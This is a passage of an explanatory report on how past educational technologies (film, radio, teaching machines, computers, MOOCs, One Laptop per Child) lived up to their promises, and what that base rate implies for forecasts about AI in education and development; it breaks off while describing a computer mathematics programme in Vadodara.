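# How past technologies promised to transform education and development performed, and what that implies for AI

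## What a base rate is and what is promised for AI

For more than a century, inventors, companies and governments have promised that a new technology would transform schooling or lift poor countries out of poverty. They made such promises about film, radio, television, computers and the internet, and in the 2020s they are making them about artificial intelligence (AI). Enough time has passed to see whether the older promises came true, and researchers have tested many of the technologies in classrooms and villages. A government considering the promises about AI can therefore check how the earlier ones turned out, as well as examine the technology itself.

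### Starting from similar cases

Suppose a builder tells a family that their new kitchen will take six weeks. The family can check the details of the plan, or they can ask ten neighbours how long their new kitchens took. Suppose eight of the ten waited more than ten weeks. The neighbours' kitchens are a *reference class*, a group of comparable past cases. The *base rate* is how often something happened in that group (here, eight times in ten), and it serves as the starting estimate for the new case. Predicting from the neighbours' record instead of the details of the plan is called taking the *outside view*.

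The details of this kitchen still matter, but only if they set it apart from the neighbours' kitchens. If the builder finished his last five jobs on time, the family has a reason to expect a better result than the neighbours got. Sounding confident isn't such a reason, because the neighbours' builders presumably sounded confident too.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. A narrow class (this builder's kitchens) closely resembles the new case but may hold only three examples, while a wide one (all home renovations in the city) holds thousands that resemble it less. People have chosen different classes for AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* groups it with steam power, electricity, computers and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, meaning that they spread through the whole economy and prompt further inventions. In Education Next's *Generative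 AI in Education* (2024), Benjamin Riley, who founded a venture on human and machine thinking, instead compared AI chatbots in schools with the classroom films of 1913. Someone who starts from electricity will expect slow early years and then enormous gains, while someone who starts from classroom film will expect very little. Both classes are defensible, and which one fits depends partly on whether the forecast concerns national income over fifty years or test scores over three years.

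### How researchers measure a gain

A base rate for benefits requires past cases with trustworthy results, and in education such results are easy to get wrong. Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder whose foundation had worked on American schools for 23 years, explained why in a talk in April 2023. A funder happens to pick talented teachers and pays them to try a new method. The teachers tell their pupils that the class is special, and scores rise whatever the method is. When the funder then takes the method to teachers who do not want it, scores may not rise.

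A *randomised trial* addresses the first half of Gates's problem. Researchers assign people, classes or schools by lot to receive a programme or not, then compare results. Good teachers and keen pupils end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so if the groups are large enough, a clear difference in scores is probably due to the programme. *One Click Away*, for example, reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In daily remedial mathematics sessions that the schools already ran, pupils chosen by lot used the online lessons of Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, and its generative AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to coach rather than hand over answers. (A generative AI tutor is a chatbot, built on a language model, that explains material to learners, questions them or gives them feedback.) A trial of this kind does not by itself solve the second half of the problem,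 because schools that agree to take part may differ from schools that would have the programme imposed on them.

Gains on different tests also need a common unit, because five points may be a much larger gain on one test than on another. Researchers divide the gain by the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils fall within one SD of the average.

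If a pupil at the 50th percentile gains 0.1 standard deviations (SD) while everyone else's scores stay the same, that pupil moves to about the 54th percentile, overtaking about four in every hundred pupils. A gain of 0.3 SD moves the same pupil to about the 62nd percentile, a gain of 1 SD to about the 84th, and a gain of 2 SD to about the 98th. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.

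The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect on everyone offered a programme, whether or not they used it. It matters for any technology that people can ignore. Suppose a school district gives a chatbot to 1,000 pupils, of whom 200 use it and gain 0.3 SD, while the other 800 never open it and gain nothing. The intention-to-treat effect is 200 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.06 SD, which moves the middle pupil to about the 52nd percentile. Comparing users with non-users would give a more flattering result, but it would lose the benefit of the lottery, because pupils who choose to log in probably differ from those who do not. The district should judge the programme by the 0.06 SD effect because it pays for all 1,000 pupils.

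### Capability, spread and benefit

People who talk about the promise of AI often fail to distinguish between what a technology can do, how fast it spreads and what good it does. The World Bank's report includes all three kinds of claim. On capability, it says that AI went from well below the best human performers in competition-level mathematics to parity with them between 2021 and 2024. On spread, it says that lower-income countries widely adopted the steam engine about 80 years after high-income countries began using it. That lag fell to 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

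Claims about how far a technology has spread depend heavily on what one counts. ChatGPT crossed borders quickly, but by April 2025 only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries had adopted it, compared with nearly 25% in high-income countries, according to the Bank's figures.

A *benefit claim* is a statement that a technology will produce a stated gain for people: more learning, longer lives, higher incomes. Neither of the other kinds of claim implies it. A chatbot can pass an examination, and a million pupils can have it on their phones, without their marks improving. The Bank concedes that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth, creating better jobs or improving services at scale "is hard to find". It found that only 0.2% of articles on the use of AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Past technologies in schools have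 most to teach about benefit claims, because what those technologies could do, such as a projector showing a film, was not in dispute.

### What people have promised

The World Bank's headline claim, published in August 2026, is that "AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century." It appears in the summary of main messages, under the instruction to be optimistic. In the more cautious foreword, the chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that AI, "wielded adroitly", could help extend medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to billions of people who lack them, and that this might take a decade instead of a century. The press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), adds the condition that governments must act swiftly to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions.

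Economists call the things a technology needs to produce benefits its complements, and in sub-Saharan Africa these are often missing. According to the World Bank, as of 2024, 32% of the region's rural schools had no regular electricity, 68% had no consistent internet access, and 89% of the region's 10-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text.

The World Bank also makes more definite claims. It says AI could "significantly boost" growth in developing economies before the end of the 2020s. Gill writes that even on the worst-case estimates, their potential growth would rise above its average for the first half of the decade. Some 16.2% of jobs in these economies could become meaningfully more productive, though the Bank does not say when or by how much. Two months earlier, in June, the Bank's economists argued that AI could end ten years of weak growth worldwide and make the 2030s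 a boom decade, according to People Daily's *Will AI make Kenya’s youth rich or redundant?* (2026).

The forecast for schools that commentators quote most freely comes from a talk Bill Gates gave on 18 April 2023 at an education technology summit in San Diego. He said AI systems would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could", but gave no date, saying only that "we're not that far". Later in the conversation he made a more modest forecast. Over the next 18 months, he said, AI would come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing, and would then improve what software could do in mathematics. GeekWire's *Bill Gates*, a news report from the same week, said the tutor would arrive "eventually". Riley, writing in Education Next the following year, combined the two statements and wrote that Gates had predicted a tutor to match any human by October 2024, which the transcript does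 not support. Gates also told his audience that over-optimism about technology in education "is constant", and that people at that conference might be guilty of it.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, was less guarded that spring. In a TED talk introducing Khanmigo, he spoke of "giving every student on the planet" a personal tutor and of what would probably be the biggest positive transformation education has ever seen, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. He set no deadline. Khan Academy's *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk* describes the benchmark he cited, a 1984 study in which Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised performance by two standard deviations. Khan presented AI as a way to offer such tutoring affordably to everyone, without quite promising Bloom's gain.

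Khan has since revised the timing. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told the education news site Chalkbeat, in an interview that WSB-TV republished as *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Some readers took that as a retreat, but Khan replied in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he was neither lowering expectations nor abandoning the work.

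The largest promises come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. His forecasts all start from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he describes as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. He guesses that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine, including reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer incidence and deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

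Amodei is less sure about poorer countries. He thinks perhaps 50% of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in the same 5 to 10 years. He calls 20% annual economic growth across the developing world a "dream scenario" and a possible goal, "not what happens by default". At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which he puts at $2,000, would reach about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten if the population stayed constant.

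He gives several reasons for doubt. He argues that intelligence directly helps with invention, but that human constraints and complexity hold economies back. Corruption and poverty reinforce each other. Automation may block the usual route to wealth for countries that have not yet industrialised, and some people may refuse technologies that would help them. Even if things go well, he expects poorer countries to close only part of the gap in the early years.

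The Gates Foundation has since put money behind similar hopes, committing at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the sum to grow, but said that AI efficiencies cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health. The foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) says that AI "could be a great equalizer—or widen the gap".

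### Which of these claims anyone can check

Checking a claimed benefit requires a measure, a date, and some idea of what would have happened without the technology. Few of the promises come with all three.

| Claim | Deadline | Measure | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century's progress in a decade (World Bank) | None | None | No |
| Faster growth in developing economies (World Bank) | Before the end of the 2020s | Growth rate | The rate, yes; AI's share of it, only by estimate |
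| AI aide giving feedback on writing (Gates) | October 2024 | No learning gain stated | Yes, as a claim about capability and spread |
| AI as good a tutor as any human (Gates) | None | Implied: learning with an AI tutor against learning with a person | A trial could confirm it; no date can refute it |
| A personal tutor for every student (The Singju Post's transcript of Khan) | None | Students with access | Access, yes; "transformation", no |
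| 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine (Amodei) | 5–10 years after powerful AI | None for a "year of progress"; disease and death rates for some items on his list | In parts |
| Half of AI's health benefits reaching the poorest countries (Amodei) | 5–10 years after powerful AI | A share of an undefined total | Only if someone first defines the total |
| 20% annual growth in the developing world (Amodei) | 5–10 years after powerful AI | GDP growth | Yes, but he offers it as a goal |
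| Equalizer or wider gap (Gates Foundation) | None | None | No; either outcome fits |

Forecasts that depend on conditions are even harder to check. If services in poor countries have barely improved by 2036, the World Bank's economists can fairly say that governments did not build the power lines. Amodei's forecast has a similar problem, because people can disagree about whether a given system counts as powerful AI, and so about when the 5 to 10 years began. But he also gives a more definite date range, writing that on an aggressive timeline all the medical advances he lists could arrive 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036.

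## Dated forecasts for classroom technology and what happened

Few promises about AI come with a date, but several older promises about classroom technology did, and most of those dates have passed. The table lists ten forecasts, including one by the Stanford historian Larry Cuban, a sceptic who expected schools to make little use of computers. The last row covers massive open online courses (MOOCs), which are university courses that any number of people can take over the internet.

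| Technology | Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Thomas Edison, 1913: books will soon be obsolete in public schools | 1923 | Schools kept their books |
| Film | Edison, 1922: film will largely or entirely replace textbooks | "In a few years" | In 1925 Edison admitted that film had gone to entertainment, and forecast the end of textbooks by 1935 |
| Radio | Unnamed enthusiasts, reported in 1930: a loudspeaker will replace the teacher | 1950 to 1960 | Radio lessons largely died out |
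| Teaching machines | B. F. Skinner, 1950s: pupils will work through lessons alone, with instant feedback | None | The machines sold badly; textbooks and training courses took over the method |
| Computer tutors | Patrick Suppes, 1966: millions of children will have a tutor to match Aristotle | A few years | In 1974 Suppes was still asking whether computer lessons saved time |
| Computer tutors | The median AI expert, 1973: a machine as good as a good human teacher will be on sale | 1988 | No such product existed |
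| Computers | Seymour Papert, 1984: the computer will "blow up the school" | None | Schools still have classes, examinations and age groups |
| Computers | Cuban, 1986: computers will rarely fill more than 5 to 10% of lesson time | None | Use grew well beyond what he expected |
| Online courses | Clayton Christensen and two co-authors, 2008: half of US high-school courses will be computer-based | 2019 | Unclear; a co-author scored it on a different measure |
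| MOOCs | Sebastian Thrun, 2012: only ten institutions of higher education will remain | 2062 | Not yet due; about 3% of participants finished their course in 2017–18 |

### Film and radio

Edison made the 1913 forecast in an interview that the New York Dramatic Mirror published on 9 July, according to Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025), a sourced collection of his statements. "Our school system will be completely changed inside of ten years," he said. Another printing of the interview, *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, gives the same deadline. On 3 August 1923, less than a month after the ten years ran out, a newspaper reported his prediction again under the headline *Moving Pictures to Replace Text Books* (1923).

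The better-known quotation dates from November 1922, when Edison told McClure's magazine that film would "supplant largely, if not entirely" the use of textbooks. He put the efficiency of schoolbooks at about 2% and thought film could reach 100%, without saying what he was measuring. Most writers copy the shortened version in Cuban's *Teachers and Machines* (1986), which Cuban took from a 1939 book about history films. The cuts distort Edison's claim only slightly, but some paraphrases distort it more. In *What past education technology failures can teach us*, the MIT researcher Justin Reich drops Edison's hedges and says he declared that film would replace all textbooks because it was 100% efficient.

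Edison was also selling the product. In 1911 he proposed renting a set of films to schools for $8 a week, and remarked that nobody could hire much of a teacher for that. In February 1925 he told Collier's magazine that the entertainment business had won and that educators had "failed to respond". In the same interview he predicted that film would make textbooks as obsolete as the horse and carriage within another ten years.

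The radio forecast comes second-hand from Emerson Jarvis, an Ohio school superintendent who favoured radio lessons. He wrote in 1930 that some enthusiasts pictured a classroom 20 to 30 years ahead with a loudspeaker in place of the teacher. He named none of them, and he thought they did the cause as much damage as the people who casually dismissed radio. Trotter (1999), in *Technology and Its Continual Rise and Fall*, reports that radio education "largely fell by the wayside". In 1927 the University of Iowa declared that radio made it "no imaginary dream" to picture an entirely different school of tomorrow, a line quoted in Rough Type's *The prehistory of the MOOC*. That forecast can't be checked in the same way because it gave no date.

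### Teaching machines and computer tutors

In 1924 the psychologist Sidney Pressey built an "Automatic Teacher", which put multiple-choice questions to students and recorded their answers. The Depression ended its chances of success. Three decades later the behaviourist B. F. Skinner built a machine that taught in small steps and told pupils at once whether each answer was right. His promise was mainly about how pupils would learn, rather than when schools would change, so it can't be checked against a deadline.

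Both inventions largely failed as businesses, but textbook publishers, companies and armed forces adopted the method of small steps and immediate feedback, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?*. Whether Skinner failed therefore depends on whether one is judging the machine or the method. Audrey Watters, who wrote a history of the machines, told The MIT Press Reader that the first pupils to get them were delighted at first but bored after about three weeks.

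Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who ran early trials of computer lessons in schools, was more definite. He predicted in Scientific American in 1966 that within a few years millions of schoolchildren would have a personal tutor as learned and responsive as Aristotle, who taught Alexander the Great. Eight years later he co-wrote a review of the evidence on teaching by radio, television and computer, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media* (1974). In it, Jamison, Suppes and Wells left to future research the question of whether computer lessons could save teaching time over longer periods and for a larger share of students.

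Others made forecasts like Suppes's. For *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked AI experts when various applications would reach the market. The median forecast for a robot tutor "on a level with a good human teacher" was 1988. Gates made much the same forecast in 2023 but gave no date for it. His 18-month deadline was for a more modest teacher's aide.

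### Computers and the end of school

In October 1984, Popular Computing quoted Papert, an MIT mathematician who helped create the children's programming language Logo, as saying, "There won't be schools in the future." He defined a school as a place with classes, teachers running examinations, children grouped by age and a curriculum. Schools that fit this definition still operate throughout the world.

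Papert later gave his own explanation of what went wrong in *Why School Reform Is Impossible*. The first school computers were in the classrooms of unconventional teachers, who used them to cut across subjects and timetables. Schools then moved the computers into separate rooms and wrote a computer curriculum, so in Papert's words "School changed the computer" before the computer could change School.

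Papert also objected to grouping computers with film and radio. He argued that historians who do so are thinking only of devices that deliver instruction. Films and textbooks do that, but a child who programs a computer is making something. If he is right, Edison's failures are weak evidence about computers. Cuban himself told Trotter in 1999 that digital technology was "clearly more powerful" than film, radio or television because it is interactive. But schools mostly used computers to deliver instruction, and anyone forecasting in 1984 how computers would affect schools needed to foresee that.

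Papert conceded that perhaps no result could have proved him wrong. Researchers had tested Logo by giving children a few hours of it a week in otherwise ordinary schools, with disappointing results. Papert replied that such an experiment could not test a claim about what might replace ordinary schools. That is a fair reply to the experimenters, but it also means that nobody can count his forecast as evidence for anything as long as schools exist.

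Cuban, by contrast, underestimated how much schools would use computers. In 1986 he predicted that computers would seldom take up more than 10% of weekly teaching time in elementary schools, and that secondary students would use them for no more than 5%. In *Confessions of a Skeptic of Computers in Schools (Part 2)*, Cuban (2015) writes that the prediction "died a quiet death". He guessed that over 30% of teachers were by then using digital devices in lessons at least once a week, and another 30 to 40% at least once a month.

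Those figures don't test Cuban's prediction, because he forecast a share of lesson time but scored himself on a share of teachers. A teacher who uses computers for one hour in a 30-hour week is a regular user by his count, but computers take up only about 3% of her lesson time, which is below both of his ceilings. So he may have been less wrong than he says. He also called twice for a moratorium on buying school computers, which school boards ignored. He predicted that most teachers would fit the machines into traditional lessons and that enthusiasts would find this unimaginative, and that has held up. He rates his overall record as half right, or "batting .500".

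Christensen, the Harvard business professor known for the theory of disruptive innovation, predicted with his co-authors in *Disrupting Class* that half of all high-school courses would be computer-based by autumn 2019. One of the co-authors, Michael Horn, later judged the prediction "largely right" in an article for the Christensen Institute. He cited a spring 2019 survey in which 35% of teachers said they used education technology every day and another 23% said most days.

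Horn had also changed the measure, this time in the forecaster's favor. That 58% includes teachers who project slides every morning, whose courses nobody would call computer-based. He is more critical of another of the book's predictions, that schools would adopt platforms where students, parents and teachers would make lessons for one another. He calls that "magical thinking".

### Online courses for the world

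Thrun, a computer scientist who co-founded the MOOC company Udacity, told Wired magazine in 2012 that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. People have mocked the forecast ever since, though it is not due until 2062. By the end of 2013, Thrun himself had given up on MOOCs, as Cuban observed at the time in *Predictions about Technology in K-12 and Higher Education for 2024*.

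Daphne Koller, a co-founder of the rival company Coursera, hoped that people with no access to higher education, especially in places with few universities, would become online students of the world's best ones. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined who enrolled in every MOOC that Harvard and MIT ran on the edX platform from 2012 to May 2018, a total of 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people. Of those who registered for a course, 52% never opened it, and the completion rates below exclude them.

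| Who | Finished, 2013–14 | Finished, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened the course | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Those who said they intended to finish | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| Those who paid for the certificate track | 44.2% | 46.0% |

Most people did not come back, either. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38% signed up for something the following year. Among the newcomers of 2016–17 only 10% did. (The text of the article gives 7%, but the numbers in its data table work out at 10%.)

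The 3% completion rate is less bad than it sounds, because the courses were free and many people who opened one had no plan to finish. Over the five years in the table, learners completed these courses about 293,000 times, which is a lot of teaching by any university's standards. But Koller hoped to reach new people, and the figures for that are bad. In the countries that the United Nations places in its lowest group for human development, learners earned 796 certificates in 2012–13 and 298 in 2017–18. Nearly all the growth in registrations came from the richest countries.

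By October 2018 every major MOOC provider had arranged with universities to offer online master's degrees, including a $22,000 business degree from the University of Illinois. Just as Edison's films found a paying audience in cinemas, the MOOC companies found one among professionals who mostly had degrees already.

### The cycle of enthusiasm

*The dubious promise of educational technologies* (Cuban and Jandrić, 2015) discusses a cycle that Cuban finds across a century of such cases. Reformers make extravagant claims for a device. Researchers then find that teachers use it little or in dull ways. Disappointment follows, and the reformers blame the teachers instead of the claims. David Tyack, Cuban's colleague and co-author, told Trotter that promoters had presented new technologies as "basically solving instructional problems" and as substitutes for teachers. Trotter writes that most of these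 technologies had "a decade or so in the sun".

Coverage of new technologies in teachers' journals also rose and fell. *A Distant View of English Journal, 1912-2012* counts articles in an American journal for English teachers. It found few pieces on silent film, then a surge of interest in film in the 1930s, after sound arrived. It also found that articles about television began in 1951, just as interest in radio faded. Such counts can't show what anyone did in class, and a device may drop out of the journals because it failed or because everybody has one.

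Cuban attributes the cycle to the working day of a teacher with 25 or more children to keep in order. The American Prospect (2001), in an account of his work, notes that films and broadcasts had to be booked in advance and set up, and often did not match the lesson. Television became easier to use once the video recorder let teachers choose when to show a programme. The tools that lasted helped teachers do what they already did. The mimeograph, an early copying machine, let them hand out worksheets, and the overhead projector let them show notes to the whole class.

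A forecast that a classroom tool would spread and last could be right even if the tool did not change teaching much. Education Week (2012) follows one set of notes from the chalkboard to transparencies, then to PowerPoint slides, then to the same slides on an interactive whiteboard. Some nineteenth-century reformers expected books to free pupils to work at their own pace, but schools mostly assigned the whole class the same pages. Horn similarly reports that many schools adopted Google Classroom, software for setting and collecting work, during the pandemic to run the lessons they already had.

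### What a list of failures can support

Most of these quotations are known today through collections of hype. Rough Type's list includes a prediction from an 1878 article that the phonograph would let machinery almost run a school, and ends with a 1999 prediction by the head of Cisco that online education would make email look like "a rounding error". None of the forecasts on the list came true, which is to be expected because it was compiled to show how often people get carried away.

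Lists of failed forecasts can make classroom technology look less successful than it was, because writers choose the most embarrassing failures. If 40 of 100 dated forecasts came true, a list of the ten worst would still include no successes. An accurate but unremarkable forecast, such as that teachers would like the overhead projector, would be left out. Some lists also treat modest suggestions as predictions. EduTech Debate puts Edison's claims alongside a 1945 proposal by William Levenson, who ran a Cleveland radio station, that portable radios should be "integrated into school life" along with blackboards.

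Forecasts collected before the results were known are better evidence. The 1973 survey of AI experts is one example, since its median includes the cautious answers as well as the wild ones. Another comes from a panel of researchers that Harvard's Educational Technology Center convened in 1986 to imagine education in 2020. Their chapters appeared as a book two years later. The panel correctly expected wireless terminals, vast networked libraries and computers in household appliances. Its plans for schools where children would spend years exploring a few subjects of their own choosing mostly came to nothing. The most accurate members were pessimists. David Cohen argued that the way schools are organised would limit the effect of new technology, and Shirley Malcom feared that poor children would get drill exercises while richer ones got something better. The others were partly describing what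 they hoped for, so their errors should count for less than Edison's.

Counting technologies instead of quotations avoids the selection problem, because if film had replaced teachers, everyone would know, whether or not anybody had predicted it. Film, radio, television, teaching machines, computers and online courses each had promoters who expected them to transform schooling or higher education. None of the six has replaced teachers, textbooks or the grouping of students by age.

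Six cases are too few, however, to show that no device will ever transform schools. If one technology in five did transform them, six failures in a row would still happen about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). If the true rate were one in two, this would happen less than 2% of the time. The six cases are also not independent, because five of the technologies entered much the same institution, with its timetable and one adult per class. The record is still strong evidence against the claim that a new device will probably transform schools within ten years.

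Reich makes the broader claim that in his years of studying education technology, he has never come across a school system that adopted a new digital technology quickly and saw lasting gains for its students. He offers his own teaching as a warning about speed. In 2003 he began teaching students to judge websites with checklists, as experts then advised. The first peer-reviewed study to demonstrate an effective method appeared in 2019, and it found that people using the checklist techniques did very poorly. Reich's claim deserves weight because he has looked harder than most. But it rests on one scholar's knowledge of the field rather than a count of cases, and few school systems have measured lasting gains from anything.

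The forecasts in the table do not help in estimating the size of learning gains. Nearly all of them are about whether a device would spread or whether schools would survive it, so the outcomes have to be scored on those questions. Edison would have been wrong about textbooks even if film had raised science marks by 0.2 SD in every school that used it.

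## Controlled trials of computers and learning software in schools

Researchers have run large controlled trials to measure how much more pupils learn with computers and learning software. In rural Peru, giving every child a laptop had no measurable effect on test scores. In Delhi, a few months of supervised practice on a computer raised mathematics scores by more than a third of a standard deviation.

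### PLATO in the 1970s

The University of Illinois started PLATO, one of the first systems for teaching by computer, in 1960 with a single terminal built around a second-hand television. By 1976 it had about 950 terminals and more than 20,000 students. The National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, helped pay for the expansion and hired the Educational Testing Service (ETS) to evaluate the results. *Evaluation of the Plato IV Computer-Based Education System in the Community College* (Appel and Murphy, 1977) covered the colleges, and *The PLATO Elementary Demonstration Educational Outcome Evaluation* (Amarel, Morgan and Swinton, 1978) covered the elementary schools.

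*The PLATO System* (Driscoll, 1987) reports that ETS and the PLATO team quarrelled over what to measure. ETS wanted to know whether pupils learned more, while the PLATO team wanted to know whether the system ran reliably and whether people used it. The sample was also a problem, because some Chicago schools that would have tested PLATO in the inner city dropped out and the project turned to volunteer teachers.

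In mathematics, ETS compared about a dozen PLATO classes in grades 4 to 6 with about a dozen others of similar ability from similar neighbourhoods. It did not assign classes at random. *Demonstration of the PLATO IV Computer-Based Education System* (Slattow, 1977), the developers' own final report, gives ETS's figures for 1974–75. On fractions, PLATO pupils averaged 5.6 points and the others 2.8, after adjustment for their starting scores. On graphs the averages were 3.9 and 2.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and on whole numbers the PLATO pupils scored slightly lower, 9.8 to 10.1. The report gives no standard deviations for these tests, so the results cannot be compared with those of later trials.

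The fractions lessons differed from the rest. Most of them adjusted their difficulty to the pupil's recent performance and kept the pupil on each skill until he or she had mastered it. They also fitted in better with what the class teacher was doing. Slattow's colleagues guessed that these features explained the result. They could not be sure, because different people had written each set of lessons, but later trials made the explanation more plausible.

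*Some "next big things" in teaching technology never quite were* (Bromley, 2015) prints an extract from a book by Bill Ferster, who quotes ETS as concluding that PLATO "had no significant impact on student achievement". ETS could well have reached that conclusion about PLATO overall even if one set of lessons worked. The fractions result is also shaky, because ETS consulted the people who wrote the lessons when it wrote the tests.

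Slattow's report contains a warning, much like the one Gates gave in 2023, that highly motivated inventors get impressive results which then dwindle to nothing under realistic conditions. A programme's *scale-up loss* is the fall in its effect when it moves from a small, well-run trial to a large system.

### The US trial of reading and mathematics software

Thirty years later the US Department of Education paid for the kind of trial that PLATO never had. It chose 16 of the 160 products that companies submitted, partly because each had some earlier evidence in its favour. Twelve of the 16 had won or been nominated for awards. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) reports the results. The researchers recruited 439 volunteer teachers in 132 schools, most of them in poorer districts, and a lottery within each school decided which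 teachers would use the software. They tested 9,424 pupils at the start and end of the 2004–05 school year.

| Classes | Average with software | Average without | Difference | Time on the software in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 1 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 0.03 SD | Almost 30 hours |
| Reading, grade 4 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.02 SD | 7 or 20 hours, depending on the product |
| Mathematics, grade 6 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 0.07 SD | About 17 hours |
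| Algebra | 37.3% correct | 38.1% correct | −0.8 percentage points | About 15 hours |

(The SD figures divide each gap by 21 points, the approximate standard deviation of the national scale for those tests.)

None of the differences is statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them. Yet between 88 and 92% of the teachers said they would use the products again, which makes teachers' approval a poor substitute for test results.

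A one-year trial may be too short, since teachers need time to learn a new tool. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) followed 115 of the teachers into a second year with new pupils. The effect improved in algebra, worsened in sixth-grade mathematics and did not clearly change in reading. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (Pane, Griffin and colleagues, 2014), a large US trial, found no gain in the first year but a gain of about 0.20 SD in high schools in the second. Experience with a product therefore sometimes improves results, but not reliably.

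Campuzano and her co-authors also reported on ten products separately. Only one, a fourth-grade reading programme called LeapTrack, had a statistically significant positive effect, equal to about 0.09 SD. That result may be due to chance, because even if none of the ten products had any effect, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

The trial tested a decision that school districts face, whether to buy a well-regarded product and give it to willing teachers. On this evidence, most of these products brought little benefit for the money. The reading licences cost about $100 per pupil per year. The trial does not show that software in general is useless, because the teachers without the new products could use other software they already had, and a few did.

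### One Laptop per Child

In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented a much bigger plan, called One Laptop per Child. It would sell governments sturdy $100 laptops, one for each pupil, and children would use them to teach themselves and each other. The idea owed a lot to Papert. Negroponte estimated that up to 150 million laptops a year could ship by the end of 2007 (Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma, 2009, *One Laptop Per Child: Vision vs. Reality*). By June 2009 the project had distributed a few hundred thousand.

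One Laptop per Child eventually distributed roughly three million laptops, about 2% of the number Negroponte had imagined for a single year. Governments paid about $200 per laptop. Peru and Uruguay were by far the largest buyers, with 902,000 and 585,000.

Peru's government let researchers choose at random which poor rural schools would get laptops first. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared about 320 schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but had not raised enrolment or scores in mathematics or language.

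Fifteen months may have been too short to see benefits, because schools might need years to work out how to teach with laptops and children might benefit in ways that show up only later. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) looked for these later benefits in ten years of government records from another 531 schools, 296 of which had won laptops in the lottery. It found no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on enrolling at university.

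This null result is much more informative than one from a small trial. By pooling the second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016, the researchers could rule out, with 95% confidence, a gain larger than 0.05 SD in mathematics or 0.03 SD in reading. Second-graders had owned a laptop for two years at most, but tests of older children showed no gain either. The results also did not improve as the schools gained experience.

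The gap in laptop access between the two groups of schools narrowed over time. From 2011 the government gave some laptops to the other schools too, which had 0.4 per pupil by 2019, while machines in the original schools broke or went missing. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, reports that the findings hold for the earlier years, when the gap was wider.

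The one worrying result is that the laptops lowered the share of primary pupils who moved up a grade each year, rather than repeating it, by one percentage point from 86.9% in schools without the programme. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the researchers' own account, notes that this estimate is only just statistically significant at the looser 10% level after adjusting for having tested academic achievement as well.

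An earlier draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), made the harm sound worse. It estimated that the programme cut the share of pupils finishing primary school on time by 2.2 percentage points and secondary school by 3.1. Its abstract in the Inter-American Development Bank's catalogue called these effects "negative and significant". But the researchers had tested many outcomes, and someone who tests twenty outcomes at the 5% level can expect about one false alarm. The body of the draft acknowledged that neither result was significant after a correction for this, and the 2025 abstract reports no significant effect on completion. The estimates barely moved (the one for finishing primary school on time became 2.1 points), so the change was mainly in how the researchers described them. The draft therefore does not prove that laptops held children back.

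Some evidence from Peru is more favorable. Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023), whose work the 2024 draft discusses, compared schools before and after they got internet access. Scores were 0.02 to 0.03 SD higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five. This was a natural experiment rather than a lottery, so schools that got connected early may have differed in other ways. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that equipment never helps or that early results show its full effect.

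### Software that raised scores

One of the most encouraging trials took place in the Indian city of Vadodara, where the state of Gujarat had given four computers to each of about a hundred primary schools, but few young pupils used them. The education charity Pratham put mathematics games on the computers and sent instructors to run sessions in half of the schools, chosen at random. Fourth-graders got two hours a week, one during lessons and one before or after school, usually with two children sharing a computer. The problems became harder or easier depending on how well the children did.

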